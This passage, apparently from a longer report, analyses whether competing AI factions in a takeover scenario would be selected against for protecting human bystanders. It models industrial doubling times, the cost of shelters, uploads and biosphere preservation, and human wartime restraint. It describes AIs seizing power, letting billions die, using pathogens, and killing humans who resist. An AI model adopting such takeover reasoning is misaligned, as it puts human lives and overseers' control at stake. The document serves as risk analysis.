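# Competitive selection against AI factions that protect human bystanders

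## The question and the argument behind it

Competitive selection against protective AI factions is a hypothesis about what would happen to humanity if several AI systems of similar strength competed for control of the Earth. It holds that an AI that uses resources to keep people alive falls behind rivals that don't, so the eventual winner is likely to be one that let people die. The amount could be trivial by any long-run measure and still decide the outcome. The idea belongs to the literature on AI takeover, which asks what would follow if AI systems escaped human control and seized power. Most of that literature deals with a single dominant AI, and rivalry between several comes up mainly in forum comments and short notes.

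Suppose two AI factions each control half of the world's factories, power stations and robots. A faction is an AI system, or a group of AIs with or without human allies, that acts as one party in a race or a war. The two factions have the same technology, and each wants to defeat the other and then take the resources beyond Earth. Some eight billion people are bystanders, who belong to neither side and whom neither side needs to defeat. Both factions put most of their output into building more machines. The first limits what it builds so that it leaves farmland for crops, filters its smelters' emissions, and holds off building industrial plants where their heat would ruin harvests. The second covers the farmland with solar panels and pollutes the air. After some months the second faction has more of everything, including weapons, and the first must either drop its limits or risk defeat.

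Protection here means whatever a faction spends or gives up so that bystanders survive. We call a faction that does this a protector and any other faction a non-protector. Whether protectors lose contests with non-protectors depends on how much protection sets them back, when the setback comes, and how close the contest is.

### How people would die without anyone wanting it

Neither faction in the example is hostile to people. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that argues for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, describes how industry alone could kill people. If an AI builds self-replicating machinery exponentially quickly, the waste products and heat from its engineering projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Heat is harder to avoid than waste because machinery turns nearly all the energy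 it uses into heat. An industry that kept doubling on the planet's surface would eventually warm it directly, even if its power were clean.

Land and energy matter too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots do nearly all the producing and consuming. Solar panels earn more than crops in region after region. Food runs short, and pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines builds up. Within a few years of the end of farming, most people have starved or died of other side effects. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI points to the energy stored in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the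 same area.

Fighting is the remaining route. Critch and Tsimerman describe states that program "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of drones. Each violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses another line, and the machines keep fighting while the states' populations die out. In another of their scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens against humans everywhere and tries to bargain with its private vaccine. A faction protecting humans in such a war would have to give up such weapons or steer the fighting away from cities, and either choice could make it lose battles.

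Another reason Soares gives for AIs to kill people is that humans who have built one superintelligence might build another. People who pose that threat are not bystanders, and a faction that removes them gains security. But Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Soares's post, argued that guarding every human with several superintelligent AIs would take little energy compared with what human bodies already use. If he is right, a faction with enough resources to provide the guards could contain the threat and treat nearly all of humanity as bystanders.

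### Three grades of protection

AIs could keep people alive without keeping the Earth as it is. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three grades of protection in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The most demanding is to preserve the biosphere by avoiding catastrophic environmental damage from industry. A less demanding option is to keep people in shelters and allow that damage, even if the oceans boil. The least demanding is to scan people's brains and keep only the uploads, digital copies that a computer can store or run. No one can do this with a human brain today, so the option exists only if the AIs develop the technology before the damage is done.

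Greenblatt's guesses for an AI in full control, some from the notes and some from his replies to readers beneath them, are these:

| Grade | What the AI does | Delay to its expansion | Share of long-run resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved biosphere | Keeps the Earth habitable and moves more of its growth into space | Under three years, probably under one | Probably under a billionth |
| Shelters | Moves people into supplied habitats, then builds without limits | Very likely under a year, probably under a month | Probably well under a billionth |
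| Uploads | Scans people before they die and keeps the copies | Similar to shelters | Perhaps a trillionth |

Under the shelter plan, the AI would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause as needed while it gathered people in, and then resume expanding. Nearly all of what the AI gives up comes from the pause. Uploading involves a similar pause, because somebody has to reach and scan eight billion people, so Greenblatt thinks that physical survival might require the AI to give up anywhere from about as much as uploading would to a thousand times more.

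People disagree about whether an upload counts as survival. Greenblatt counts it as survival if the person consents, or would accept it on reflection, but counts a copy that nobody ever runs as a death. Soares thinks most people would call such outcomes death. The answer affects competition because a faction that accepts stored copies as protection has a much smaller burden than one that insists on living bodies and a habitable environment.

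### Why protection looks cheap for a single dominant AI

The usual argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity rests on the absolute cost, meaning the share of all the resources it could ever reach that it loses by protecting people. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from slower industry. Burning the biosphere for fuel would add a little speed, which he called a rounding error next to the delay. Greenblatt reached similar figures two years later, with a delay of probably less than a month and a loss of less than a billionth.

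Delay reduces the fraction of the universe that can be reached, because each year expansion carries some distant galaxies beyond the range of any probe that sets out later. If that loss happens over roughly ten billion years, which is the right order of magnitude, a year's delay loses about one part in ten billion of everything within reach, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion. Even three years' delay would lose less than a billionth. A loss of one trillionth corresponds to a delay of under four days.

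Anything the AI gives up later is small compared with this. Greenblatt considers even giving humanity an entire star negligible next to the initial delay, at least for an AI that is patient and has no special preference for nearby resources. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also be a small sacrifice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for the Earth. Powering only human bodies would take 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts for each of eight billion people.

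Yudkowsky concludes that none of this will save anyone. A man with $170 billion does not hand over $77 just because he would not miss it, and an AI with no interest in humans will not leave the gap. Christiano replies that an extremely small interest would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or on honouring gods they do not believe in. Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, counting both concern for humans and the hope of a reward from others who care about humans, such as aliens. The argument about competition does not depend on who is right, because it assumes that a faction does care about humans and concerns what happens to that faction.

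All of these estimates are guesses. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derived the length of the delay from a model of how fast an AI economy would grow or how much heat it would give off. Christiano wrote that the answer depends heavily on the dynamics of the transition, that views like MIRI's would suggest hours or days instead of months, and that he had not thought about the subject much. Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. For a single dominant AI, the uncertainty barely affects the argument, because the loss from even a ten-month delay would be under a billionth. If the AI has a rival, whether the argument holds could depend on whether the delay is a day or a month.

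### The exception for competition

Both men made an exception for AIs that compete with one another. Christiano observed that going a couple of days faster gains a society almost nothing, but can give one party in a conflict a much larger share of the total. An AI at war with other AIs might therefore have to develop as fast as possible, or take resources from humans, to win. He called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He ranked it above three others: weak AIs kill people while seizing power, AIs want something incompatible with human life, or AIs do not care about humans. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources.

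The remark has some force given Christiano's other guess. He thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, and that a lead of a couple of days might decide a war. On those figures, the protector's delay is about fifteen times the lead that could defeat it. The relevant measure is how much smaller the delay makes the protector than its rival at a given moment. This depends on how fast industry grows, not on the number of galaxies within reach. The timing makes the disadvantage worse, because the delay comes early, while the AIs still depend on the Earth and would be fighting over it.

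Greenblatt's version concerns industry more than war. In it, a small motive to keep humans alive would not be enough if several AIs were competing in a massive industrial race, they could not coordinate, and protecting humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. He also noted that if only some of the AIs want to expand quickly, the expansion happens anyway unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

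How much weight he gave to this case is hard to read off his numbers, but it was not much. Given an AI takeover, he expected about half of all living people to die and put literal extinction at about 25%. The total has three sources:

- Industrial expansion: a 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, and a 15% chance of extinction.
- The takeover itself: about 25% of people killed on average, and a 5% chance of extinction, in worlds where industry has not already caused it.
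- An active wish to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them: an 8% chance of many deaths, and a 4% chance of extinction.

The race falls under industrial expansion and is only one of three reasons he gave for why a small motive might fail there. The others are that the AI is too impatient to accept even a month's delay, and that it is irrational or never gets round to acting on so minor a goal. He gave the three together a probability of about 20%, then lowered it to 15% because some AIs might care enough about humans to give up more for them. Combined with his 85% probability that the AI has the motive at all, this means the motive would exist but fail in about 13 of every 100 takeovers. If the three reasons had equal shares, which this report assumes only to give a sense of scale, the race would account for about four of those. In a later reply to readers, he raised his estimate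 for industrial expansion to perhaps a 35% chance that more than half of humanity dies, but he did not say that competition was the reason.

The writer who considered competition the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover did not estimate its probability. The other writer gave numbers but attributed only a small share of the total to competition. Others put the total much higher for reasons that don't depend on rivalry between AIs. John Clark Levin, in notes from 2026, expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover, partly because humans would fight back.

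### The argument in five premises

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt went on to set out the argument in full. It can be put as five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Protection is a net cost.** Even after adding in whatever help living humans provide, the protector is weaker during the contest than it would have been without protecting them.
2. **The protector cannot postpone it.** A faction that wants to fill distant galaxies with monuments can compete as ruthlessly as any rival and build them after it has won, which is the thought behind what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. A faction that wants today's people to live has to keep them alive in the meantime.
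3. **The cost is larger than the protector's lead.** A faction that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can lose a month and remain ahead. One that is level with its rival cannot. How much a given deficit matters also depends on how strongly a small difference in strength affects the chance of winning.
4. **The contest ends on Earth.** One side wins before any faction can grow and defend itself from beyond the planet. A protector that had already escaped into space could lose ground on Earth and still survive.
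5. **The rivals cannot agree to share the burden.** If both factions accepted the same limit on heat and pollution, and each could check that the other was keeping to it, both would slow down together and neither would gain on the other.

If all five hold, a faction that is still protecting bystanders when the contest is decided will probably not win. The conclusion fails if any one is false, and whether some of them hold depends on the grade of protection. Stored brain scans, for instance, reduce the burden of protection and let a faction postpone part of it, since the faction can scan people during the war and revive them afterwards.

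The conclusion can be read in two ways. In the first, protectors keep protecting and lose. The contest then selects on values, removing the factions that care about humans and leaving one that doesn't in control of the future. In the second, protectors foresee this, stop protecting, and stay in the race. The contest then selects only on conduct, and the winner may be a faction that cared about humans all along but let them die in order to win. Most bystanders die either way, but what follows could be very different. A winner that still cares might revive whoever it managed to scan, and might shape the rest of the future in ways that people would have wanted. The outcome depends partly on how firmly a faction is committed to protection. A faction that would never abandon bystanders is the most vulnerable to defeat, while one that weighs their survival against its other preferences can stop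 protecting them if it starts losing the war.

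## How a small delay becomes a large disadvantage

If industry is doubling every month, a faction that delays its growth by a month to protect human bystanders will be half the size of its rival. The same delay would make almost no difference to a single dominant AI. Its absolute loss is tiny because a month is so short compared with billions of years of expansion. The relative loss is how much smaller the protector is than its rival at a given moment because of the delay. It depends on how long the delay is compared with the doubling time, which is the time a faction's industrial base takes to double.

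Suppose two factions start with equal industry and the same doubling time, D, but the one that protects bystanders stops growing for a period d. Once it resumes, it stays a time d behind its rival, so its industry is 2^(−d/D) times the size of its rival's. The table gives this fraction for several delays.

| Doubling time | 3-day delay | 30-day delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 99.7% | 97% | 71% |
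| One year | 99.4% | 94% | 50% |
| Six months | 98.9% | 89% | 25% |
| 30 days | 93% | 50% | 0.02% |
| One week | 74% | 5% | Effectively zero |

After the pause, the fraction stays the same as long as both factions keep doubling. A slowdown has a proportional effect, so a protector that grows at half speed for 60 days falls as far behind as one that pauses for 30 days.

This gap matters mainly because a rival that is temporarily larger can use its advantage to take what both factions want. Without a contest, the slower faction would reach the physical limits on growth a month late and catch up. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an essay that makes this point about countries. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country far ahead of the others could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's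 resources before they catch up.

If a protector pauses to build something, faster industry shortens the delay. Shelters that take a tenth of a doubling time to build would delay the protector by about 37 days when industry doubles yearly and three days when it doubles monthly, and the protector ends up 7% smaller in both cases. This may be why Christiano thought the delay would be hours or days, not a month, if AI developed as fast as MIRI expects. Faster industry doesn't speed up some other tasks. Crops take a season to ripen, and there are limits on how fast people can travel. The 5% in the bottom row of the table therefore describes an unusual case, in which industry doubles every week but protecting people still takes a month.

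### How fast automated industry could double

National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. At that pace, an economy that paused for a month would fall 0.2% behind one that didn't. The most detailed estimates for an automated economy come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), he assumes that AI and robots can do all human work and that no other technology improves. Growth then depends on how fast factories, mines and power stations can together produce more factories, mines and power stations.

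Binder calculates this from US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and from data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. Replacing the workers with robots adds little to the cost, because a $30,000 robot that does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. He finds that an economy that reinvested all its output would take between nine months and 1.2 years to double, after allowing for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and the time it takes to build things. Data from other industrial countries give similar results.

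*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes the economy can adapt its production methods. Factories without people need no offices, and when growth is this fast, cheap machines that wear out early are a better investment than durable ones. Because labour is nearly free, older methods that used more workers and less equipment, like those of a 1947 steel mill, also make sense again. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

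New technology could shorten the doubling time further. Forethought estimates that it will be about a year soon after AI can do all human work, but considers it plausible that industry could eventually double in weeks. Two Forethought researchers discuss the case for weekly doubling in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* The last of the three phases they describe is manufacturing with atomic precision. An engineer who commented on Part 3 made a cruder estimate of about five weeks, assuming that machines built at a fifth of their normal size would work faster.

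These figures are open to doubt because they all assume full automation, and most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that these economists are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

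Growth would also be slower at first, because today's economy is set up to make consumer goods and services and has few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), total output takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four. A faction that lost a month at that stage would end up only about 1% behind.

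Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that robot production currently doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from a base of only 16,000 a year. Sudden demand, as in the Second World War or the war in Ukraine, has typically multiplied yearly growth in output by 1.4 to 2.2, which would cut the doubling time for established types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The supply of precision gears would currently limit production of humanoids to about 500,000 a year. These figures describe an earlier stage than Binder's, because Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

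Construction time is a more basic obstacle to very fast growth. In Binder's simple model, new equipment starts producing only after a lag, and making equipment more productive helps less and less once the lag is longer than the doubling time. With a three-month lag, industry could double every week only if each machine produced about 300,000 times its own value in a year. With a one-week lag, each machine would need to produce about 70 times its value. Weekly doubling therefore requires machines that other machines can build and put to work within days, far faster than any present factory can manage.

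A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all this output. Another replied that an arms race, the relevant case here, could absorb any amount of it. A third suspected that chip factories would limit production. Binder doubted this, though he had not investigated chips in detail.

The best-supported estimates of doubling time range from about four months to two years. In that range, a 30-day delay leaves the protector between 3% and 16% smaller than its rival. The much larger gaps in the lower rows of the table depend on technology that nobody has built.

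### Fixed bills and constant shares

A pause is only one way to pay for protection. A protector might instead have a fixed bill, such as the cost of supplying a set number of people with food and air. Let K be its industrial base, K₀ the base it starts with, and g the rate at which it grows when it reinvests everything. With a bill of F per year,

dK/dt = gK − F.

The solution is K = F/g + (K₀ − F/g)e^(gt), while the rival's base is K₀e^(gt). Dividing the first by the second and letting time run on, the protector settles at

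1 − F/(gK₀)

of its rival's size. Here gK₀ is the output that the protector could have reinvested in the first year if it had stayed at its initial size. A bill equal to 1% of initial output therefore leaves it 1% smaller for good. The bill soon becomes tiny compared with the economy, but the machines that the first payments would have bought would have gone on to build others. Half of the final gap comes from payments made during the first doubling time, and another quarter from those made during the second.

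The same spending leaves a much smaller final gap if it starts later. If it starts at time s, the industry is already e^(gs) times as large, so the final gap is e^(−gs) times what it would have been with an immediate start. If the industry doubles every year, waiting one year halves the gap, and waiting ten years reduces it about a thousandfold.

How much of its output a faction must give up depends on how many people it supports and how well. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If a faction with half the world's industry kept half the world's people at that standard, it would settle at no more than a fifth of its rival's size. If it tried to support everyone at that standard, they would consume more than it produces and its industry would shrink. Keeping people merely alive would take far less. Even so, a faction whose rivals contribute nothing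 has to support all of humanity from its own output, so the smaller the faction, the larger the share it gives up.

The resources needed for protection could also grow with the faction. If protection takes a constant fraction c of output, perhaps because every new factory needs filters and cooling that a non-protector leaves out, the protector grows at (1 − c)g instead of g. After its rival has doubled n times, the protector is 2^(−cn) times its rival's size, which tends to zero as n grows. In Binder's example, two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second.

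The table compares the three kinds of cost. The pause assumes yearly doubling.

| Protector's cost | Size relative to rival after 1 doubling | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 30-day pause | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| A fixed bill of 10% of initial output | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A constant 10% of output | 93% | 71% | 50% | Zero |

After one doubling, the three protectors are almost the same size, so a short contest depends on how much each one gives up at the beginning. Over a long contest, only giving up a constant share of output makes the protector negligible relative to its rival through growth alone, and a small share takes a long time to do so. At 1% of output, the protector would need 100 doublings to fall to half its rival's size. It keeps growing throughout, and its smaller relative size matters only if the rival can use its greater strength against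 it.

### The parallel with saving in markets

Economists have studied a similar process among investors. In their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Lawrence Blume and David Easley ask which traders hold the wealth in a market in the long run. Each trader consumes part of its wealth every period and bets the rest on future events. A trader's chances depend on its survival index, which is the logarithm of its discount factor (a measure of patience) minus a measure of how far its beliefs are from the truth. In their simplest example, the discount factor is also the fraction of wealth that the trader saves. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

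If two traders have equally accurate beliefs, the wealth of the one that saves less shrinks relative to the other's by the same proportion every period. A trader that saves 95% of its wealth each period has about a third as much after 100 periods as a competitor that saves 96%. Spending a constant share on protection has the same effect as spending it on consumption, because the reason for the spending doesn't change the result. When Blume and Easley look at fixed rules of behaviour instead of preferences, they find that a trader with the highest saving rate and correct beliefs is selected over everyone else. Some perfectly rational traders lose because they prefer to consume more.

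Better judgement can make up for lower saving, so a protector that forecasts more accurately than its rivals might keep pace while spending more than they do. But a trader with worse judgement can also get ahead by saving more. In one example, two traders start with equal wealth, and one wrongly expects an asset to triple the money invested in it when it will only double it. The mistaken trader therefore saves more, and after ten periods the trader with correct beliefs has less than 2% of their combined wealth.

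That example depends on an incomplete market, where traders cannot bet on every possible event, so the better-informed trader cannot profit from the other's mistake. The main result assumes complete markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove it for any allocation in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. The result also requires that traders live forever and that total resources stay within fixed bounds. When resources grow without limit, survival also depends on how quickly each trader's satisfaction levels off as it consumes more, and a trader with a lower index can end up with nearly everything.

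AI factions in an industrial race would break several of these assumptions. Their resources would grow explosively, they could seize each other's property, and the contest might end after a few doublings. So we can't use the theorem to predict who would win. But it shows that an actor that spends less on growth can lose its position even under peaceful trade, and that other advantages can offset the loss.

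### When growth speeds up

The calculations so far assume that both factions grow at a constant rate. Forethought argues that growth could instead accelerate, because a larger economy can build more AI and robotic workers, which make it grow faster. The faction with the larger economy would then grow faster than its rival, widening any initial gap.

If factions double in size every year, a month's delay leaves a protector at 94% of its rival's size. In the equation that Forethought uses for its illustrations, a protector that starts at this size falls to 61% by the time the rival has grown tenfold, and to 14% by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold. Under accelerating growth, even a single pause can eventually reduce a protector to a negligible fraction of its rival's size.

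Trade and copying both work against a growing lead. Economies that trade with each other tend to grow together, though factions at war would presumably trade little. Copying may matter more, because the leader has to discover new technologies, while those behind can steal them, take apart captured machines or learn from what the leader's products do. Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to its own argument and is unsure whether a leader could prevent it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated such races under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs, copying and the difficulty of expanding quickly eroded the lead, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was still small, so a protector has reason to decide early how far behind it is willing to fall.

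### What each grade of protection would cost

The three grades of protection (uploads, shelters and a preserved biosphere) combine these burdens in different ways. Uploads come closest to a single pause, because storing the copies afterwards takes very few resources. Shelters require a pause while the faction builds them and moves people in, then a fixed amount of resources for supplies, repairs and guards. In Greenblatt's shelter plan, the AI builds up its industry first, so providing the shelters sets it back less. A faction in a contest could do the same if the environment stayed habitable for long enough.

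Preserving the biosphere is harder to classify. Greenblatt treats it as a delay, but while it lasts it could work like a constant share, because the protector has to give up some of the fastest ways to grow, such as burning fossil fuels. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy that didn't burn them would take closer to two years than one to double. If the protector doubles every two years and a rival that starts at the same size doubles every year, the protector will be a quarter of the rival's size after four years. That amounts to a two-year delay, far more than the month that Christiano guessed for keeping the Earth livable. The disadvantage stops growing when the rival also has to give up fossil fuels, or when clean power becomes as cheap. Limits on heat would be worse if they stopped the protector's growth on Earth altogether, because its relative size would then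 halve each time the rival doubled.

A protector's restraint also doesn't stop its rivals from damaging the environment. As they expand, it may have to purify more air and water, cool more buildings and replace more lost harvests, so the output needed for protection rises over time. If that amount grows at half the rate of industry, the final gap between the protector and its rival is twice as large as it would be with a fixed amount. If it grows as fast as the rival's industry, the gap keeps widening. For example, if protection starts at 10% of the protector's output and grows at that rate, the protector is about 31% of its rival's size after the rival has doubled ten times, compared with 50% if protection always used 10% of its output. After about 14 doublings, protection would have used up everything the protector had.

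Once people live in sealed shelters with their own air, water and food, further damage outside adds little to the resources needed to keep them alive, unless rivals attack the shelters themselves. A faction that first tried to preserve the biosphere might therefore switch to shelters as its rivals' pollution got worse. It would save the most resources by switching before protecting the biosphere became very demanding, but it would then have to build the shelters while its industry was smaller and each one took a larger share of its output.

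## Whether protecting people can strengthen a faction

The calculations so far include the resources that protection uses but not what living people contribute. People run nearly every power station, mine and chip factory on Earth, and they command its armies. A faction that keeps them alive and on its side might gain more resources than it uses to protect them. Protection would then be an advantage, and the first premise of the argument would fail. Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies "for some transitional period". Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how useful those allies are and how long the period lasts.

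### What people have to offer

Software can take over office work quickly, but physical work needs robots, which take time to build. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If one humanoid robot running around the clock did the work of four people, replacing all of them would take nearly 900 million robots. By Denain and Rivière's figures, manufacturers would need about eight years to build that many if production kept doubling every six months from today's low level, and more than six years to build enough to replace a tenth of the workers. Other kinds of robot would shorten these times, and the shortage of precision gears would lengthen them.

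Losing some workers would harm a faction much sooner than losing others. A power grid would probably fail within days or weeks if its operators walked out. Installed chips keep working for years, so a faction could survive longer without the people who make them, but it couldn't add computing power. Making chips takes specialised suppliers in several countries, so a faction might still need people for that work long after robots had taken over its power stations.

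| What people provide | When a faction stops needing it |
|---|---|
| Labour | Robots can do nearly all physical work, including building more robots |
| Upkeep of power and chip supply | Machines can run and repair the grid, and later the whole chip supply chain |
| Territory | The faction can take and hold land, ports and mines without any government's consent |
| Legitimacy | Its factories and weapons obey it directly, so it no longer relies on officials and soldiers to follow orders |
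| Allies | Human armies, including those with nuclear weapons, can no longer affect who wins |

Nobody has good estimates of when these points would come, and they might come at different times. A faction could win a quick military victory and still need the labour of the people it ruled for years afterwards.

A faction with no concern for humans would still feed the engineers who run its power stations, and it could let everyone else starve. The value of human labour therefore doesn't in itself give an advantage to a faction that protects people. Any advantage must come from help that people would give to such a faction but withhold from one that doesn't protect them.

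Workers might have good reasons to withhold their cooperation from a faction that doesn't protect bystanders. Engineers whose relatives were starving could strike or sabotage the plant. Even workers whose families were safe could see that a faction that abandons people it doesn't need will abandon them too, once robots can do their jobs. Their best chance would be to resist while the faction still depended on them. A protector can more believably promise to keep supporting workers after it stops needing them, because it already supports people who do nothing for it.

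A non-protector might respond by supporting everyone until its robots were ready. During that time, it would devote as many resources to support as the protector, and neither would gain on the other.

### Whether people would fight back

Levin doubts that people would passively starve while industry ruined their harvests, as the argument has so far assumed. In his 2026 notes, he argues that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die only as a side effect, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost at once. It would also have to care about humans just enough to do this without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards. Levin adds that societies tend to hold up under attack until their defences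 give way, and then collapse. Once armies, hospitals and power grids stopped working, people would be far easier to kill.

Levin is writing about a single superintelligence. If there were two factions, human resistance could help the one that protects people. Its rival would have to use machines and weapons against people it would otherwise ignore. Those people would in effect be fighting on the protector's side, and many of them would no longer be bystanders.

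But resistance also gives a faction a reason to kill. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more trouble securing a takeover without doing so. An AI that had won only partial power might also exterminate most people to keep it. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic.

People who can change the outcome are useful allies to a protector, which gives a non-protector a reason to kill them. Whether their help outweighs that danger depends on how easily the non-protector can kill them. An engineered pathogen would not harm machines, so a non-protector might use one to end human resistance with little effort, while the protector would have to defend eight billion people against it. The non-protector's main reason to hold back would be its own need for human workers, which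 would fade as robots replaced them.

A faction that protects people could also face resistance, because it too is seizing power and many people would refuse to move into shelters or have their brains scanned. If it had to force them, it would make enemies as well as allies.

### What human wars show about restraint

Armies have faced a version of this choice for centuries, and political scientists have studied whether sparing civilians puts them at a disadvantage. Alexander Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) examines wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and gives two main reasons why governments attack civilians. Some are desperate to win a long war of attrition and to save lives on their own side, while others want to conquer and annex land. His *Restraint or Propellant?*, which covers wars between 1900 and 2003, finds that democracies were significantly more likely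 than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more in wars of attrition.

Both reasons could apply to AI factions. Two evenly matched factions in a long war would be in the situation that has most often led states to give up restraint, and a faction that wanted farmland for solar panels would have a motive much like that of a state seeking to annex territory. But Downes's findings about why states attack civilians don't show that such attacks work, because desperate governments may try things that fail.

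Counting victories doesn't settle whether attacking civilians works. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, note that Downes has pointed to several wars won by a side that had victimised civilians. They also warn that a government may start attacking civilians because it is already losing, in which case the tactic would be correlated with defeat even if it helped.

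The purpose of the killing also matters. *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?* (Cochran and Downes, 2010) distinguishes attacks meant to make an enemy government surrender from attacks meant to get rid of a population. The first kind can only work on an enemy that cares about the victims. A rival could therefore force concessions from a protector by threatening humans, but not from a non-protector. Calculations that count only delays and expenses omit this disadvantage of protection.

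#### Bombing in Vietnam

Other researchers compare places within a single war, which avoids the problem of counting victories. Kocher and his colleagues studied more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets between July and December 1969. American officers had rated each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. A hamlet counted as bombed if an air strike hit within two kilometres of its centre. Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still fully controlled by them in December, compared with 51% of the others. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, 39% of the bombed ones had moved towards the government, compared with about 50% of the rest.

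The Americans may have bombed the places where the insurgents were already strongest, which could explain the pattern. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and the pattern remained. They also used a statistical method that relies on earlier levels of control to isolate the effect of the bombs. Its estimates are too large to take literally. In one version, bombing moves a hamlet nine points on a scale from one to five, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

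Better evidence for the direction of the effect comes from Dell and Querubin, who studied the algorithm the US used to choose bombing targets in Vietnam. It rounded hamlets' scores, so nearly identical hamlets could fall on different sides of a threshold and receive different amounts of bombing. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring military regions that used different strategies. Relying on overwhelming firepower seems to have led to more insurgent attacks than trying to win people over.

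#### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), followed Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009, using records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks. They assume that once they account for how violent a district has been, chance largely decides whether a stray bullet or a roadside bomb kills a passer-by. Insurgents attacked more often after the US-led Coalition killed civilians and less often after they killed civilians themselves, so killing civilians hurt whichever side did it.

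How much killing civilians harmed the side responsible is less clear. When Condra and Shapiro match weeks with similar histories of violence, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicts 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, which implies about one extra attack in an average district. Their main regression gives an effect about 60 times smaller. The reaction also varied by area. Killing civilians did the insurgents no clear harm in Sunni areas, where they had the most support.

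Condra and Shapiro think these effects arise because civilians who are angry with one side tell the other what they know. Insurgents can hide only if their neighbours keep quiet. Consistent with this, the effects appeared for gun attacks and roadside bombs, which neighbours can often report in time, but not for rockets fired from a distance. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* later measured tips directly, using declassified records from Iraq. The records show that the Coalition received fewer tips after government forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

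In *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025) found that when insurgents in Afghanistan harmed civilians in many more incidents, the government and its allies received slightly more tips, about one extra every two weeks in an average district. They used such tips to clear bombs, raid safe houses and detain suspects.

#### Shelling in Chechnya

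The main evidence on the other side is Lyall (2009), *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, which examines 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005. Lyall argues that the choice of village was close to random, because one base fired at irregular times and places to keep rebels from moving about, and soldiers at the other base often fired by accident or while drunk. He paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one and counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike.

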